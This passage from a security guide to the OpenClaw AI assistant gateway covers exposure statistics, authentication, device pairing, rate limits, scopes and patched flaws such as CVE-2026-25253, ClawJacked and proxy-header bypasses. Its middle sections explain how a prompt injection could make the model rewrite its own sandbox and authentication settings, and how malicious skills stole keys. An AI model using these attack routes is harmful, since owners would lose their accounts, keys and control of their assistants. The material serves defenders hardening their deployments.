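The counts also differ in what they treat as one instance. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances had 28,663 different internet addresses. HEAL Security gives 42,900 addresses in 82 countries for a later stage of the same research, and CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* gives 135,000 instances, also in 82 countries. The matching number of countries suggests that the two figures describe the same stage. If so, SecurityScorecard was counting about three instances per address, and the number of machines would be much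 closer to 43,000 than to 135,000.

Cruz's count of 30,000 instances is cumulative: he scanned port 18789 across the whole internet once a day and added up every instance he had seen. Fewer than 30,000 were online on any one day, because people were trying out the assistant on cheap servers and then deleting the servers. His figure for 1–27 January comes from a slower scan of hundreds of ports, which he warns caught only some of the running gateways.

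The evidence doesn't show that total exposure fell, though some owners surely closed their ports. CyberDesserts reports a 53% drop in six weeks, from 135,000 to 63,070, and credits publicity about security, but it compares SecurityScorecard's count of instances with a figure from Censys. Compared with SecurityScorecard's count of 42,900 addresses, 63,070 would be an increase of 47%. Censys's own figures rose from 21,639 at the end of January to 85,478 in early April.

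The figure of 245,000 gateways that appeared in reports in May is the sum of Cyera's separate results from Shodan and ZoomEye, so it counts machines in both databases twice. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, more sensibly gives the two results as a range of 65,000 to 180,000.

The figure of 500,000 is harder to explain. Maor said the same check had shown 230,000 a week earlier, and VentureBeat does not give his search terms. One week after the interview, CyberDesserts found 63,070 live instances in the same database, and a week after that Censys counted 85,478. In its October report, Censys counted a total of 267,915 addresses in July for all 44 AI products it tracked, including OpenClaw. That is hard to reconcile with half a million live OpenClaw gateways in March. Maor's search may have included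 old records or counted one machine under several names. The Watchboard's figure of 605,904 raises the same doubt.

A preview of the Censys (2026) report put the total for AI products at more than 294,000 addresses, about a tenth higher than the final figure.

### Reachable, unprotected and exploitable

These totals don't show how many assistants a stranger could instruct, and there is no reliable count of those. Censys noted in January that most of the instances it found still required a token. In the same period, *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, an alert from HKU ITS, a university IT service in Hong Kong, reported more than 900 instances without authentication. Some gateways were open then because their owners had turned authentication off, and others because a proxy made strangers look like local users.

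Estimates of how many gateways an attacker could take over are based on known flaws, mostly in outdated versions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of SecurityScorecard's deployments were vulnerable, while Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that 12,812 of the 40,214 deployments, or 32%, would let an attacker run commands. SecurityScorecard's own page gives 35.4%, which matches the 15,200 exploitable instances in VentureBeat's list divided by the 42,900 addresses. The same 15,200 would be only 11% of the headline figure of 135,000. Exploiting a flaw may also require more than a reachable port, such as a stolen token or an owner who opens a malicious link.

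The scans also don't show that anyone broke in. SecurityScorecard linked 549 instances to earlier breaches, but that doesn't mean the intruders used OpenClaw. Some of the machines may be abandoned experiments with no accounts attached, and some are probably decoys that researchers set up. But the scans can also miss gateways behind a proxy or a Cloudflare Tunnel, and Censys knew of no reliable figure for how many owners used one.

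Many of the exposed gateways are on rented servers. On 31 January, at least 30% of those Censys found were on servers run by the Chinese company Alibaba, though Censys suspects that its view of the internet inflated the share. Two months later, CyberDesserts found about half on the clouds of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and many of the rest with European and American hosting companies. This fits Cruz's explanation. A rented server usually has no home router in front of it to block strangers' connections, so one setting or one published Docker port is enough to expose the gateway.

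CyberDesserts points out that closing the port removes a gateway from the counts of exposed ones but leaves the assistant with the same tools and accounts. Scanning for the port also continues. On 31 March, GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, recorded 9,993 addresses probing port 18789 and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Some of the 9,993 may have been looking for other software. If a Docker update or a new container reopens the port, a stranger may well find it before the owner notices.

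## Authenticating the programs and devices that connect

A firewall or private network limits who can reach the gateway's port, but a houseguest's laptop or another program on the same server may still reach it. The gateway therefore checks each client that connects. Most clients must present both a credential, usually the gateway's token, and a key that identifies the device.

### Tokens, passwords and Tailscale logins

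The setting gateway.auth.mode selects the credential. The default is "token", and "password" works almost identically. In both modes all clients share one secret, which a client can send in either the token field or the password field, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth*. The practical difference is that OpenClaw generates the token, while people tend to make up passwords. A third mode accepts the identity that a reverse proxy passes on. The mode "none" turns the check off and is only for private networks.

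An owner can generate a replacement secret with "openssl rand -hex 32", which prints 32 random bytes as 64 hexadecimal characters. OpenClaw applies a new token or password from the settings file without a restart, as long as the mode stays the same. The owner then has to update the remote clients and should check that the old secret no longer works.

Tailscale can replace the secret on the control page. When Maya opens the page on her phone through Tailscale Serve, Serve adds a tailscale-user-login header that contains her login name. Another program could forge this header, so the gateway checks it, according to OpenClaw's *Tailscale*. The gateway reads the phone's network address from a second header and uses the Tailscale service on its own machine, with the command "tailscale whois", to look up who uses that address. It accepts the request only if the result matches the login name. The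 request must also arrive through a separate listener that the gateway opens for Serve, so the same headers sent to port 18789 don't replace the token.

As documented, this check confirms that the name is genuine but not that it belongs to the owner. It also assumes that every program on the gateway's machine is trustworthy, so an owner who runs other people's software there should set gateway.auth.allowTailscale to false.

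The HTTP interface, which other programs use to send the assistant work, now requires the normal credential. Before version 2026.2.21, the gateway also accepted Tailscale headers on HTTP routes, so someone on a trusted network could use those routes without the token or password, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-32045* (2026).

### How a new device pairs

Device pairing gives each phone, browser or computer its own identity. It relies on a key pair, as Telnyx's webhook signatures do. The device signs with its private key, and the gateway checks the signature with the public key.

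Suppose Maya connects a new laptop to the gateway over her home network:

1. The laptop creates a key pair. Its device ID is a fingerprint of the public key, a short code calculated from it, so another device cannot use the same ID with a different key.
2. The laptop connects, and the gateway sends a challenge containing a nonce, a value meant for this one connection.
3. The laptop signs the nonce together with its device ID, the gateway token and the access it is asking for. It returns the signature and its public key.
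4. The gateway checks that the ID matches the key, that the signature is valid and recent, and that it contains the right nonce. It also checks the token.
5. The gateway doesn't know this laptop, so it stores a pairing request and refuses the connection with the message "pairing required".
6. On the gateway's machine, Maya runs "openclaw devices list" to see the request and "openclaw devices approve" with its ID to accept it. The request expires after five minutes.
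7. When the laptop reconnects, the gateway issues it a device token, which is valid only for the role and access that Maya approved.

The laptop signs a new nonce every time it connects, even after pairing, so a recorded signature can't be replayed because it contains an old nonce. Someone who copied only the laptop's device token therefore could not use it to open a lasting connection, though malware on the laptop could probably copy the private key too.

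Maya could still approve the wrong request, as she could with message senders, so she should compare the request's details with the laptop in front of her. On a Mac, OpenClaw's approval window shows the device's name, platform, address and requested access, and highlights requests to run system commands or act as an administrator. Pressing Return alone does not approve the request.

Some shortcuts combine the steps. The command "openclaw dashboard", run on the gateway's machine, opens a single-use link that gives one browser permanent administrator access. This is OpenClaw's preferred method for the owner. A phone's setup code gives the phone a more limited token, which cannot approve other devices or change the gateway's settings.

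A computer that connects as a node, so that the assistant can run commands on it, normally needs one approval to pair and a second for the commands it offers. Before version 2026.3.31, pairing alone made those commands available. Maya can instead copy a link from the control page that covers both approvals, including permission to run shell commands if the node offers them. The link expires after ten minutes, but OpenClaw's *Node pairing* warns that a device paired with it stays paired until the owner removes it.

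The approval step has also failed. According to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), a client with the shared token or password could present an unapproved device and claim administrator rights for it. The developers have since fixed the flaw. An attacker needed the shared secret, which already gave full control through HTTP, and this helps explain the medium severity rating of 5.3 out of 10.

### Connections that need no approval

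The gateway approves some devices without asking the owner:

| Connection | What the gateway approves | Default | Setting under gateway.nodes.pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the gateway's own machine | New devices, and later requests for more access | On | autoApproveLocal |
| From a node on a private network that the gateway can log in to over SSH | The node and the first set of commands it offers | On | sshVerify |
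| From a node in an address range the owner has listed | The node, but not its commands | Off | autoApproveCidrs |

OpenClaw treats a connection through an SSH tunnel as local, because the traffic comes out on the gateway's machine. A client that reaches Maya's server through her tunnel can therefore pair without a prompt. OpenClaw allows this on the assumption that someone who can log in to the machine can already read the gateway's token there. That assumption fails for an SSH key that only permits forwarding, or for a Mac that several people use. In those cases the owner should set autoApproveLocal to false.

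The gateway's SSH check is on by default. When a machine asks to pair, the gateway logs in to it over SSH, reads its device ID and public key there, and approves the request only if both match exactly. People have reported this default as a vulnerability, but the developers reject those reports because an SSH login alone is not enough to approve a request. A neighbour on the same Wi-Fi would fail the check. Malware running under Maya's account on a laptop that the gateway can log in to might pass it, so she may prefer to turn the check off if she rarely adds nodes.

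Browsers on other machines normally still need the owner's approval, and so do remote devices that later request a different role or wider access.

### How long guessing would take

An attacker who can reach the port but has no credential can try to guess the shared secret. The time this takes depends on the number of possible secrets and the number of guesses the gateway allows. For a password on a list of 14 million common ones, trying the whole list takes

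14,000,000 / 300 = 46,667 seconds, or about 13 hours, at 300 guesses a second, and

14,000,000 / 10 = 1,400,000 minutes, or about 2.7 years, at 10 guesses a minute.

On average the attacker finds the password halfway through. The same calculation for other secrets gives:

| Secret | Possibilities | All of them at 300 a second | All of them at 10 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit PIN | 1 million | 56 minutes | 69 days |
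| Password on the list | 14 million | 13 hours | 2.7 years |
| 24 random hexadecimal characters | 2⁹⁶ | 8 × 10¹⁸ years | 1.5 × 10²² years |
| Random 256-bit token | 2²⁵⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁶⁷ years | 2.2 × 10⁷⁰ years |

A rate of 300 guesses a second is realistic for a gateway without a limit. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* reports hundreds of guesses a second through the owner's browser, at a time when the gateway did not limit local connections. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that a list of common passwords would run out in under a second. At that speed the list could hold only a few hundred entries, so the claim is consistent with 13 hours for 14 million guesses.

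OpenClaw's security audit warns when a token or password has fewer than 24 characters. Length is only a rough guide to strength, because "passwordpasswordpassword" has 24 characters and an attacker might well try it.

OpenClaw's *Rate limiting* gives the current limits:

| What the gateway counts | Limit for each network address | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tokens and passwords | 10 in 60 seconds | Five-minute lockout |
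| The same from a browser page | 10 in 60 seconds | Five-minute lockout, even for local connections |
| Wrong webhook credentials | 20 in 60 seconds | One-minute lockout |
| Open connections that have not yet authenticated | 128 at once | The gateway refuses further ones |

The owner can change the first limit under `gateway.auth.rateLimit`. A connection that sends no credential does not count as a failure. For browser pages on the gateway's own machine, the gateway counts failures separately for each website the pages came from.

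An attacker who makes nine wrong guesses a minute should never trigger the lockout and would need about three years to try the whole list. But the limit applies to each address separately, so an attacker with 1,000 addresses, each making nine guesses a minute, could finish in about 26 hours. The limits therefore give a weak password little protection against someone who controls many machines. Restarting the gateway also clears the counts.

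By default, the lockout doesn't apply to programs on the gateway's own machine unless they connect as a browser page, so that a mistyped token can't shut the owner out. The gateway instead slows its replies after repeated failures, but a program can get around the delay by opening many connections at once. A program running under the owner's account can read the token from the settings file and has little need to guess it, so the exemption matters more on a machine with several user accounts.

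Rate limits can also contain flaws. From version 2026.2.25 until the fix in 2026.5.26, some callers could bypass the limit for clients other than browsers, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-62220* (2026). A random 256-bit token would still have been safe, since even a trillion guesses a second would cover only a negligible fraction of the 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. For a gateway with a password from the list, the limit was the main protection.

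### What a client may do after it connects

Once a client has authenticated, its scopes determine what it may do. A scope is a named permission, and OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* defines about ten of them for clients that control the assistant. The most important are:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| operator.read | See status, logs and conversations |
| operator.write | Also send messages, use tools and pass ordinary commands to nodes |
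| operator.admin | Everything, including changing the settings |
| operator.pairing | Approve, reject and remove devices |
| operator.approvals | Answer the prompts that ask whether a command may run |

These limits apply to approvals too. Someone with operator.pairing but not operator.admin can give a new device only scopes they already have, and cannot approve a node at all. Otherwise a limited client could approve a second device with more access than its own.

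Write access is still broad, because a client with operator.write can instruct the assistant, and on an unmodified installation the assistant runs shell commands without asking for approval. Read access may include other people's conversations. If Tom only wants to ask about the calendar, a Telegram account with few tools gives him much less access than a paired laptop with operator.write.

On the HTTP interface, the shared token always grants full control, regardless of scopes. The token doesn't identify who sent it, so the gateway cannot tell Maya's script from a guest's. Named roles, which a team can use to restrict its members, don't apply to the shared token either, so members who have the token can bypass those restrictions.

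Owners can hand the token over without realising what it grants. The gateway has an option, off by default, to imitate OpenAI's programming interface so that existing chat programs can talk to the assistant. An owner who turns it on and connects Open WebUI, a web-based chat program, enters the gateway's token in a field labelled "API key". An AI provider's key lets an app spend money on a model, but the gateway's token lets it run the assistant's tools with the owner's accounts. That may be acceptable for a copy of Open WebUI on Maya's own server, but she should not enter the token into an app that somebody else hosts or give it to a guest. For mobile apps, OpenClaw's *OpenAI chat completions* recommends pairing the device instead, so that the phone never has to store the shared token.

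The gateway of PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents, avoids much of this problem by letting the owner create several tokens and give each one read, write or admin access. A guest's token could then be read-only, and the owner could cancel it without disturbing the other clients. The owner has to set up a policy for this, because without one PraisonAI gives every authenticated client all scopes. An OpenClaw owner can't use the shared token to give an HTTP program limited access, and the developers recommend a separate gateway for callers the owner doesn't trust.

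### Who may change the access rules

Anyone who can edit the lists and settings that control access can give themselves more access. OpenClaw allows only clients with operator.admin to make these changes, but two flaws, both since patched, let other clients make them by another route.

The first flaw involved clients with write access. The gateway blocked them from editing the settings directly, but they could still change the settings by sending the chat command /allowlist. According to OSV's entry for CVE-2026-35621, the cause was a missing check. The developers had already made the /config and /plugins commands require administrator rights from such clients, but not /allowlist. If the owner had not set commands.allowFrom, as was common, a write-only client could add senders to the lists for private chats and groups.

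An entry added this way could have outlasted the access used to add it. If Maya had paired a tablet and given it write access, and a thief had used it to add a Telegram account to allowFrom, removing the tablet would not have removed the account. Version 2026.3.24 fixed the flaw. An owner who paired devices with limited permissions before then should recheck the lists, because updating does not show who added an entry.

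The second flaw concerned a tool, also called gateway, that the model can use to change the assistant's configuration, for example when the owner asks in a chat for a different model. The tool is available only in the owner's conversations, but a prompt injection in one of them could still make the model call it. The developers therefore kept a list of settings that the model was not allowed to change.

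According to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*, the list omitted the sandbox rules, the gateway's own authentication and the choice of plugins, among other settings. Version 2026.4.20 made the list longer, but it was still incomplete because OpenClaw kept gaining settings and somebody had to add each sensitive one by hand. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) reports that a manipulated model could still change how commands ran and where credentials went, and that the changes survived a restart.

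In version 2026.4.23 the developers replaced the list of forbidden settings with a list of permitted ones. The model may now change only some prompt and model settings and the rules on when the assistant must be mentioned in a group before it answers. The gateway rejects every other change, including changes to new settings until a developer adds them to the list. If a developer forgets to update the new list, the owner may have to change a harmless setting by hand, whereas an omission from the old list could open the sandbox. A manipulated model might still use the permitted settings to make the assistant answer group messages that don't mention it, but the check on who sent those messages would still apply.

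The fix covers only the gateway tool. By default, the assistant can run commands without asking for approval, so an injected instruction could still change the access rules by editing the settings file directly. An owner can prevent this by running the assistant's commands in a sandbox that cannot reach the .openclaw folder, or by withholding both the shell and the file-editing tools from any agent that reads email or web pages.

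## When a remote request passes as a local one

The gateway decides whether a connection is local mainly by the address it comes from. Only a program on the same machine can connect from 127.0.0.1. OpenClaw lets local devices pair without approval and normally exempts local programs from the lockout, because the owner's command-line program and desktop app connect from that address, and anything running under the owner's account can already read the gateway's token from the disk.

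A connection's source address identifies only the program that opened it, and that program may be passing on someone else's request. A reverse proxy opens connections for every visitor to a website, and a browser opens connections that web pages initiate. A stranger's request can reach the gateway from 127.0.0.1 through either. Researchers published attacks on OpenClaw by both routes within five weeks in early 2026.

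### Visitors behind a reverse proxy

If Maya runs nginx on the same server as her gateway, every visitor's request reaches the gateway from 127.0.0.1. A proxy can pass on the visitor's own address in the X-Forwarded-For header. Anyone can set that header, so the gateway should trust it only if it comes from a proxy that the owner has listed under gateway.trustedProxies.

Until 26 January 2026, a gateway without that setting treated every request from a proxy on its own machine as local. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026), written for the company Pillar Security, traces the cause in the gateway's source code. It also reports that a gateway required no credential if its owner had set neither a token nor a password.

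Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester and founder of the security firm DVULN, found gateways on the internet that strangers could control. MITRE (2026), the non-profit that maintains the main catalogue of software flaws, dates his findings to 25 January. By his account, which Krebs on Security (2026) quotes, a cursory search turned up hundreds of exposed servers. Through a misconfigured control page, a stranger could read the assistant's complete settings file, including API keys, bot tokens and the secrets for connected accounts. They could also download the conversation history from every connected chat app, or "months of private messages and file attachments, everything the agent has seen."

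O'Reilly added that an intruder could message the owner's contacts as the owner, and hide or change messages before the owner read them. According to MITRE, he also gave an assistant instructions through its chat page and gained root (administrator) access inside its container.

O'Reilly's figure doesn't show how many of the servers a stranger could have accessed. Censys found a few days later that most gateways still required a token. AppSec Adventures' *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026), which summarises O'Reilly's post of the same name, attributes the open gateways to misconfiguration and leftover development defaults.

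O'Reilly, whose account name is orlyjamie, wrote the fix with Steinberger. They explain in *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy (#1795)* that the old code could also approve a stranger's device automatically. With the fix, a request that carries proxy headers counts as local only if it comes from a listed proxy. The project's changelog lists the fix after version 2026.1.24-2, so that version and earlier ones lack it. On the same day, the developers began requiring authentication by default.

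O'Reilly told 404 Media that this kind of misplaced trust in proxies has affected ordinary software for decades, and that even experienced developers overlook it (*Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*).

Attackers were looking for these gateways. Fogel and Cohen ran the decoy gateway mentioned earlier and recorded traffic from seven addresses, one of which sent 67% of it. One visitor checked that the gateway was real, then listed its agents and conversations, and then asked for its settings. Visitors also tried to downgrade the connection. Fogel and Cohen think these attempts suggest that attackers were finding gateways without the latest fixes, but a decoy can't show whether such attempts worked on real gateways.

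At that time, the gateway sent its settings, including the keys in plain text, to any authenticated client. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) reports that a month later the gateway blanked out the secrets and left only the names of the settings. Someone who could instruct the assistant might still have used its tools to look for the keys.

### A correct and an incorrect proxy header

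The current gateway is stricter than the January fix and rejects requests from an unlisted local proxy if they rely on its token or password. Web requests fail with the message "proxy_attribution_required". An owner who gets this message after installing nginx needs to list the proxy:

```json5
{ gateway: { trustedProxies: ["127.0.0.1"] } }
```

The proxy must also write the header safely. OpenClaw gives these nginx lines as examples:

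```nginx
# correct: replaces whatever the visitor sent
proxy_set_header X-Forwarded-For $remote_addr;
proxy_set_header X-Real-IP $remote_addr;

# incorrect: keeps the visitor's value and adds to it
proxy_set_header X-Forwarded-For $proxy_add_x_forwarded_for;
```

Suppose a visitor at 198.51.100.7 sends a request with the header "X-Forwarded-For: 127.0.0.1". With the correct line, nginx discards the visitor's value and the gateway receives "198.51.100.7". With the incorrect line, the gateway receives "127.0.0.1, 198.51.100.7" and must determine which address to trust.

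Up to version 2026.2.19-2, the gateway trusted the left-most address, which in this example is the forged one. OSV's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph* gives 2026.2.21 as the fixed version. Until version 2026.3.22, the gateway could still accept forged loopback addresses in these headers, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30525 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), which rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10. Both flaws could weaken the login checks and let an attacker avoid the limit on wrong guesses. A proxy with the correct line would have removed the forged address before it reached the gateway.

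Leaving out the X-Forwarded-For header is another mistake, because the gateway recognises forwarded requests by their headers. nginx adds this header only if its configuration includes a line for it, so without that line a stranger's request may again look local. The stranger would still need the token, but the gateway might approve their device without asking Maya.

The correct line works as intended only if visitors connect to nginx directly. If a service such as Cloudflare forwards their requests, $remote_addr contains Cloudflare's address, and one visitor's wrong guesses could lock out the others. Maya would then have to configure nginx to take the visitor's address from Cloudflare's header, but only for connections from Cloudflare's servers.

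### Letting the proxy supply the user's identity

With the settings above, visitors still need the gateway's token or password. In "trusted-proxy" mode, a reverse proxy handles login instead and sends the user's name to the gateway in a header. The gateway can then limit what each person may do over HTTP, which it can't do with a shared token. But anyone who can forge the header can log in as the owner.

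| What must be true | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The proxy checks every user's login | Strangers get in without one |
| The proxy replaces any identity header that a visitor sends | A visitor can claim to be the owner |
| Only the proxy can reach the gateway's port | Visitors can try to bypass the login |
| trustedProxies lists the proxy's address and no wider range | Another machine in the range can write the header itself |
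| If the proxy shares the gateway's machine, no other program there can imitate it | A local program can claim to be the owner |

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a proxy on the gateway's machine connects from 127.0.0.1 like every other local program. OpenClaw's *Trusted Proxy Auth* (2026) shows that in February the developers began to require owners who used this mode with a gateway on loopback to list a loopback address in trustedProxies. Any local program could then pass the address check and supply the owner's name. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* reports the flaw and gives 2026.5.18 as the first fixed version.

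The gateway now refuses identity headers from loopback unless the owner sets gateway.auth.trustedProxy.allowLoopback to true. SecureLayer7 advises these owners to require another header that other programs can't easily forge, such as a signed statement from the proxy. This helps only if something verifies the signature, since any program can send a header with the right name. For a proxy on the same machine, keeping the gateway's token or password is simpler.

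Device approval is also a weaker second check in this mode. If a browser can't create a device key, the gateway may admit the control page based on the proxy's login alone. An owner can turn on automatic approval for browsers that have a key.

### How a web page can reach loopback

The second route is through the browser and needs no proxy or open port. When Maya visits a website, her browser runs the site's code on her laptop. If her gateway is on the same laptop, that code may be able to connect to the gateway at 127.0.0.1.

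Browsers limit this with the same-origin policy, which stops a page from reading data that belongs to another site. An origin is the combination of protocol, site name and port, such as https://example.com. The policy does not block WebSockets, the lasting connections that OpenClaw's control page uses. The browser sends the page's origin in a header called Origin, and the server has to decide whether to accept the connection.

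Luz, who works at Oasis Security, compared the main browsers in February 2026. Chrome and Edge had begun to ask for permission before a public page could contact local addresses, but the prompt did not cover WebSockets. Firefox's prompt covered them, but it was on by default only for people who used strict tracking protection. Safari blocked the connection if the page itself used HTTPS. These rules were still changing, so owners should rely on the gateway's own checks rather than the browser's.

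### CVE-2026-25253: a link that sent the token elsewhere

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), published on 1 February, describes a flaw in the control page. A link to the page could specify which gateway it should connect to. The page saved that address without asking, connected to it at once and sent along the owner's stored token. A link that specified an attacker's server therefore gave the attacker the token.

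If the owner's gateway was exposed, the attacker could log in directly with the stolen token. Most people ran OpenClaw on loopback, where an outsider couldn't use the token, but depthfirst's researcher found another flaw that got around this. The gateway accepted WebSocket connections from any website, so a hostile page could use the owner's browser to connect and present the token.

The token carried administrator rights, so the page could use the gateway's ordinary functions to turn off the approval prompts, move commands out of the sandbox and run one on the owner's machine. This took milliseconds once the owner had opened the page. According to depthfirst, OpenClaw prompted before dangerous commands by default at the time. It no longer does, so the attack would not need to turn off the prompts under today's defaults.

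The fix makes the control page ask for confirmation before it connects to a new gateway. depthfirst lists versions up to 2026.1.24-1 as vulnerable, but the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), lists every version before 2026.1.29. Owners should go by the official record, because it also covers 2026.1.24-2. depthfirst also advises replacing a token that may have leaked, since the attacker can keep using it after the owner updates.

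GCVE (2026) includes a 3 February assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It rates exploitation as "poc", meaning that a working demonstration existed but CISA knew of no attacks. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* also mentions no confirmed widespread exploitation. Both date from the first days after the flaw became public.

### ClawJacked: a web page that guessed the password

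On 26 February, Oasis Security published a different flaw, which it named ClawJacked. The owner did not have to click a special link or even have the control page open. Any website they visited could try to guess the gateway's password through their browser. According to Luz, this was possible because of three weaknesses:

- **Origin check.** The gateway checked the origin only for the control page and the built-in web chat. A client states its own type when it connects, so a hostile page could claim to be the command-line program and skip the check.
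- **Guessing.** The limit on wrong passwords did not apply to connections from loopback, which made the high guessing speeds mentioned earlier possible.
- **Device pairing.** Once the page had the password, the gateway approved it as a new local device without telling the owner.

The hostile page then had administrator access. It could instruct the assistant, read logs and conversations, and add scheduled tasks that would keep running after the owner closed the page. Updating may not remove a device or task that a page already added.

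The first weakness shows that the developers had only partly solved the problem behind the earlier attack. In January, depthfirst had found that the gateway didn't check the origin of connections. By late February it did, but only for two types of client. The developers reasoned that command-line programs and phone apps don't run in a browser, so their connections needed no check. That would have been safe only if the gateway could verify which type of client was connecting.

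Oasis demonstrated the whole attack. OpenClaw's developers released the fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of Oasis's report. Gateways with a randomly generated token were at much lower risk.

Some reports confuse the two flaws. RootShell (2026), for example, describes ClawJacked under the number CVE-2026-25253. An owner who looked up that number would conclude that updating to version 2026.1.29 was enough, but a web page could still guess the gateway's password in that version.

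| | CVE-2026-25253 | ClawJacked |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | 1 February 2026 | 26 February 2026 |
| What the owner did | Opened a malicious link or page | Visited a malicious page |
| How the attacker got in | The control page sent them the token | They guessed the password |
| Did a strong secret help? | No | Yes |
| First safe version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |
| Evidence of use | Demonstration; no confirmed attacks by early February | Demonstration; Oasis reports no attacks |

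The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that nobody used ClawJacked. Oasis found that the gateway did not log failed guesses from loopback, and a successful attack would have looked like an ordinary local connection.

### How the gateway checks browser requests now

The gateway now checks the origin of browser connections regardless of the client type given. In "trusted-proxy" mode, however, it still skipped this check if a request carried proxy headers. If the owner had logged in to the proxy, a hostile page could have used their browser to open an authenticated connection. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) rates this as high severity and lists 2026.3.11 as the fixed version.

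When the owner opens the control page from another machine, the gateway by default accepts the origin in gateway.publicOrigin. The owner can replace this with a list under gateway.controlUi.allowedOrigins. For a control page at https://assistant.example, Maya would list exactly that origin. The wildcard "*" allows every website, which removes the protection.

The setting gateway.controlUi.dangerouslyAllowHostHeaderOriginFallback weakens the check less obviously. With it on, the gateway accepts any page whose origin matches the site name in the request. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the owner of a hostile website changes the site's address to 127.0.0.1 after the page has loaded. The browser then treats the gateway as part of that website, so the two names match. OpenClaw leaves the setting off by default, and owners should keep it off.

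An origin check protects the owner's browser from other people's web pages. It does not stop programs outside a browser, which can put any value in the Origin header.

The gateway now counts wrong guesses from local browser pages separately for each origin, so one hostile page can't lock the owner out of the control page. But an attacker with many websites gets a few guesses from each, which is another reason to use a random token.

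Device approval mainly protects against remote connections, since local ones usually don't need approval. Today, an attacker with a stolen token would also need Maya to approve their device before they could open a lasting connection from another machine. Device approval does not cover the HTTP interface, so an attacker with the token can still get in through an exposed gateway.

### What can still reach loopback

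Loopback keeps out other machines, but not other programs or user accounts on the same machine. If Maya's lodger has an account on her computer, file permissions can keep him out of her .openclaw folder, but he can still connect to port 18789. A container normally has its own loopback address, but if it uses the host's network, it shares the host's loopback address, so a program inside it can reach the port too.

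The gateway's own local traffic can also expose its token. OpenClaw controls the Chrome browser through a debugging interface on loopback. Before version 2026.2.22, it sent this token when checking whether the interface was available, so a hostile local program could intercept it and log in. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-22174* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity and estimates almost no chance of exploitation, since an attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine.

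A program running under Maya's account doesn't need such a flaw, because it can read the token from the disk. A stronger token or a stricter origin check wouldn't stop it. Her remaining protection is to run the gateway on its own machine or under its own operating-system account, and to install as little other software there as possible.

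## How API keys have leaked, and how to limit the loss

The owner's disk holds the gateway's token and other secrets, including provider API keys. A thief can use the token only if they can reach the gateway, but a provider key works from any computer, so they can start spending the owner's money at once.

### What the assistant holds

OpenClaw spreads its secrets over several files in the .openclaw folder. OpenClaw documents these locations:

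| Secret | Where it is | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Provider keys | A database for each agent, openclaw-agent.sqlite; sometimes openclaw.json or .env | Paid model use on the owner's bill |
| Telegram or Discord bot token | openclaw.json, an environment variable or a separate file | Control of the bot, including messages people send it |
| WhatsApp login | creds.json, under credentials/whatsapp | The owner's own WhatsApp account |
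| Logins for connected tools | state/openclaw.sqlite | The connected account, within the access the owner granted |
| Gateway token | openclaw.json | Control of the assistant, if the thief can reach the port |
| Transcripts | The same database as the provider keys | Private conversations and any passwords in them |

Connected tools usually log in with an access token, which expires after a while, and a refresh token, which the program uses to get a new access token. A thief who copies the refresh token can therefore keep using the account until the owner or the service cancels that token.

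An assistant keeps working after someone copies its API key, so the owner may first learn of the theft from a bill. This also makes leaks hard to count. Many reports count keys that a stranger could have read, but far fewer show that someone took a key and used it.

### Add-ons that went for the settings file

Many of the skills that owners add to OpenClaw come from a public registry called ClawHub. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* describes ClawHavoc, a campaign in which attackers uploaded malicious skills to the registry. Researchers first found 341 of them, and by February 2026 the number was over 800, or about a fifth of all skills there. The attackers mainly targeted .clawdbot/.env, the file where OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot, kept its keys in plain text.

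No sender check could have prevented this, because the owner installs the skill. The attackers didn't need to find a flaw in OpenClaw either, because the skill had the same file access as the assistant.

The campaign was a real attempt at theft, but the counts are of skills, including any that nobody installed, so they don't show how many people were victims. Auth0, which sells login software, also writes that OpenClaw keeps every key in one plain-text file. According to the documentation, OpenClaw now keeps provider keys in a separate database for each agent. A malicious skill can still copy a database, so the change does little to protect an owner who installs such a skill.

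### Keys that leaked without a thief

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents, many of them OpenClaw assistants, post and reply to each other. At the end of January 2026, anyone on the internet could read its database. News reports described 1.5 million leaked keys. The security company Wiz, which reported the problem to Moltbook, found about that many access tokens, one for each registered agent, but only about 17,000 people behind the agents.

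The tokens were for Moltbook itself, so somebody who copied one could post as the owner's agent but couldn't charge anything to the owner's model account. However, the database also held private messages in which some agents had sent each other provider keys. Wiz's finding shows that the data was open, but not whether anybody else had read it first.

Secrets also end up in logs. Suwansathit and colleagues found OpenClaw adapters that wrote Telegram bot tokens to a log, and people often post their logs publicly when they ask for help. OpenClaw now removes the secrets it recognises from logs and transcripts, and owners can't turn this off. They can use the logging.redactPatterns setting to add patterns for secrets it would otherwise miss, such as a password in an unusual format. For sharing diagnostics, the report from "openclaw status --all" is safer than the raw log because it leaves out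 secrets.

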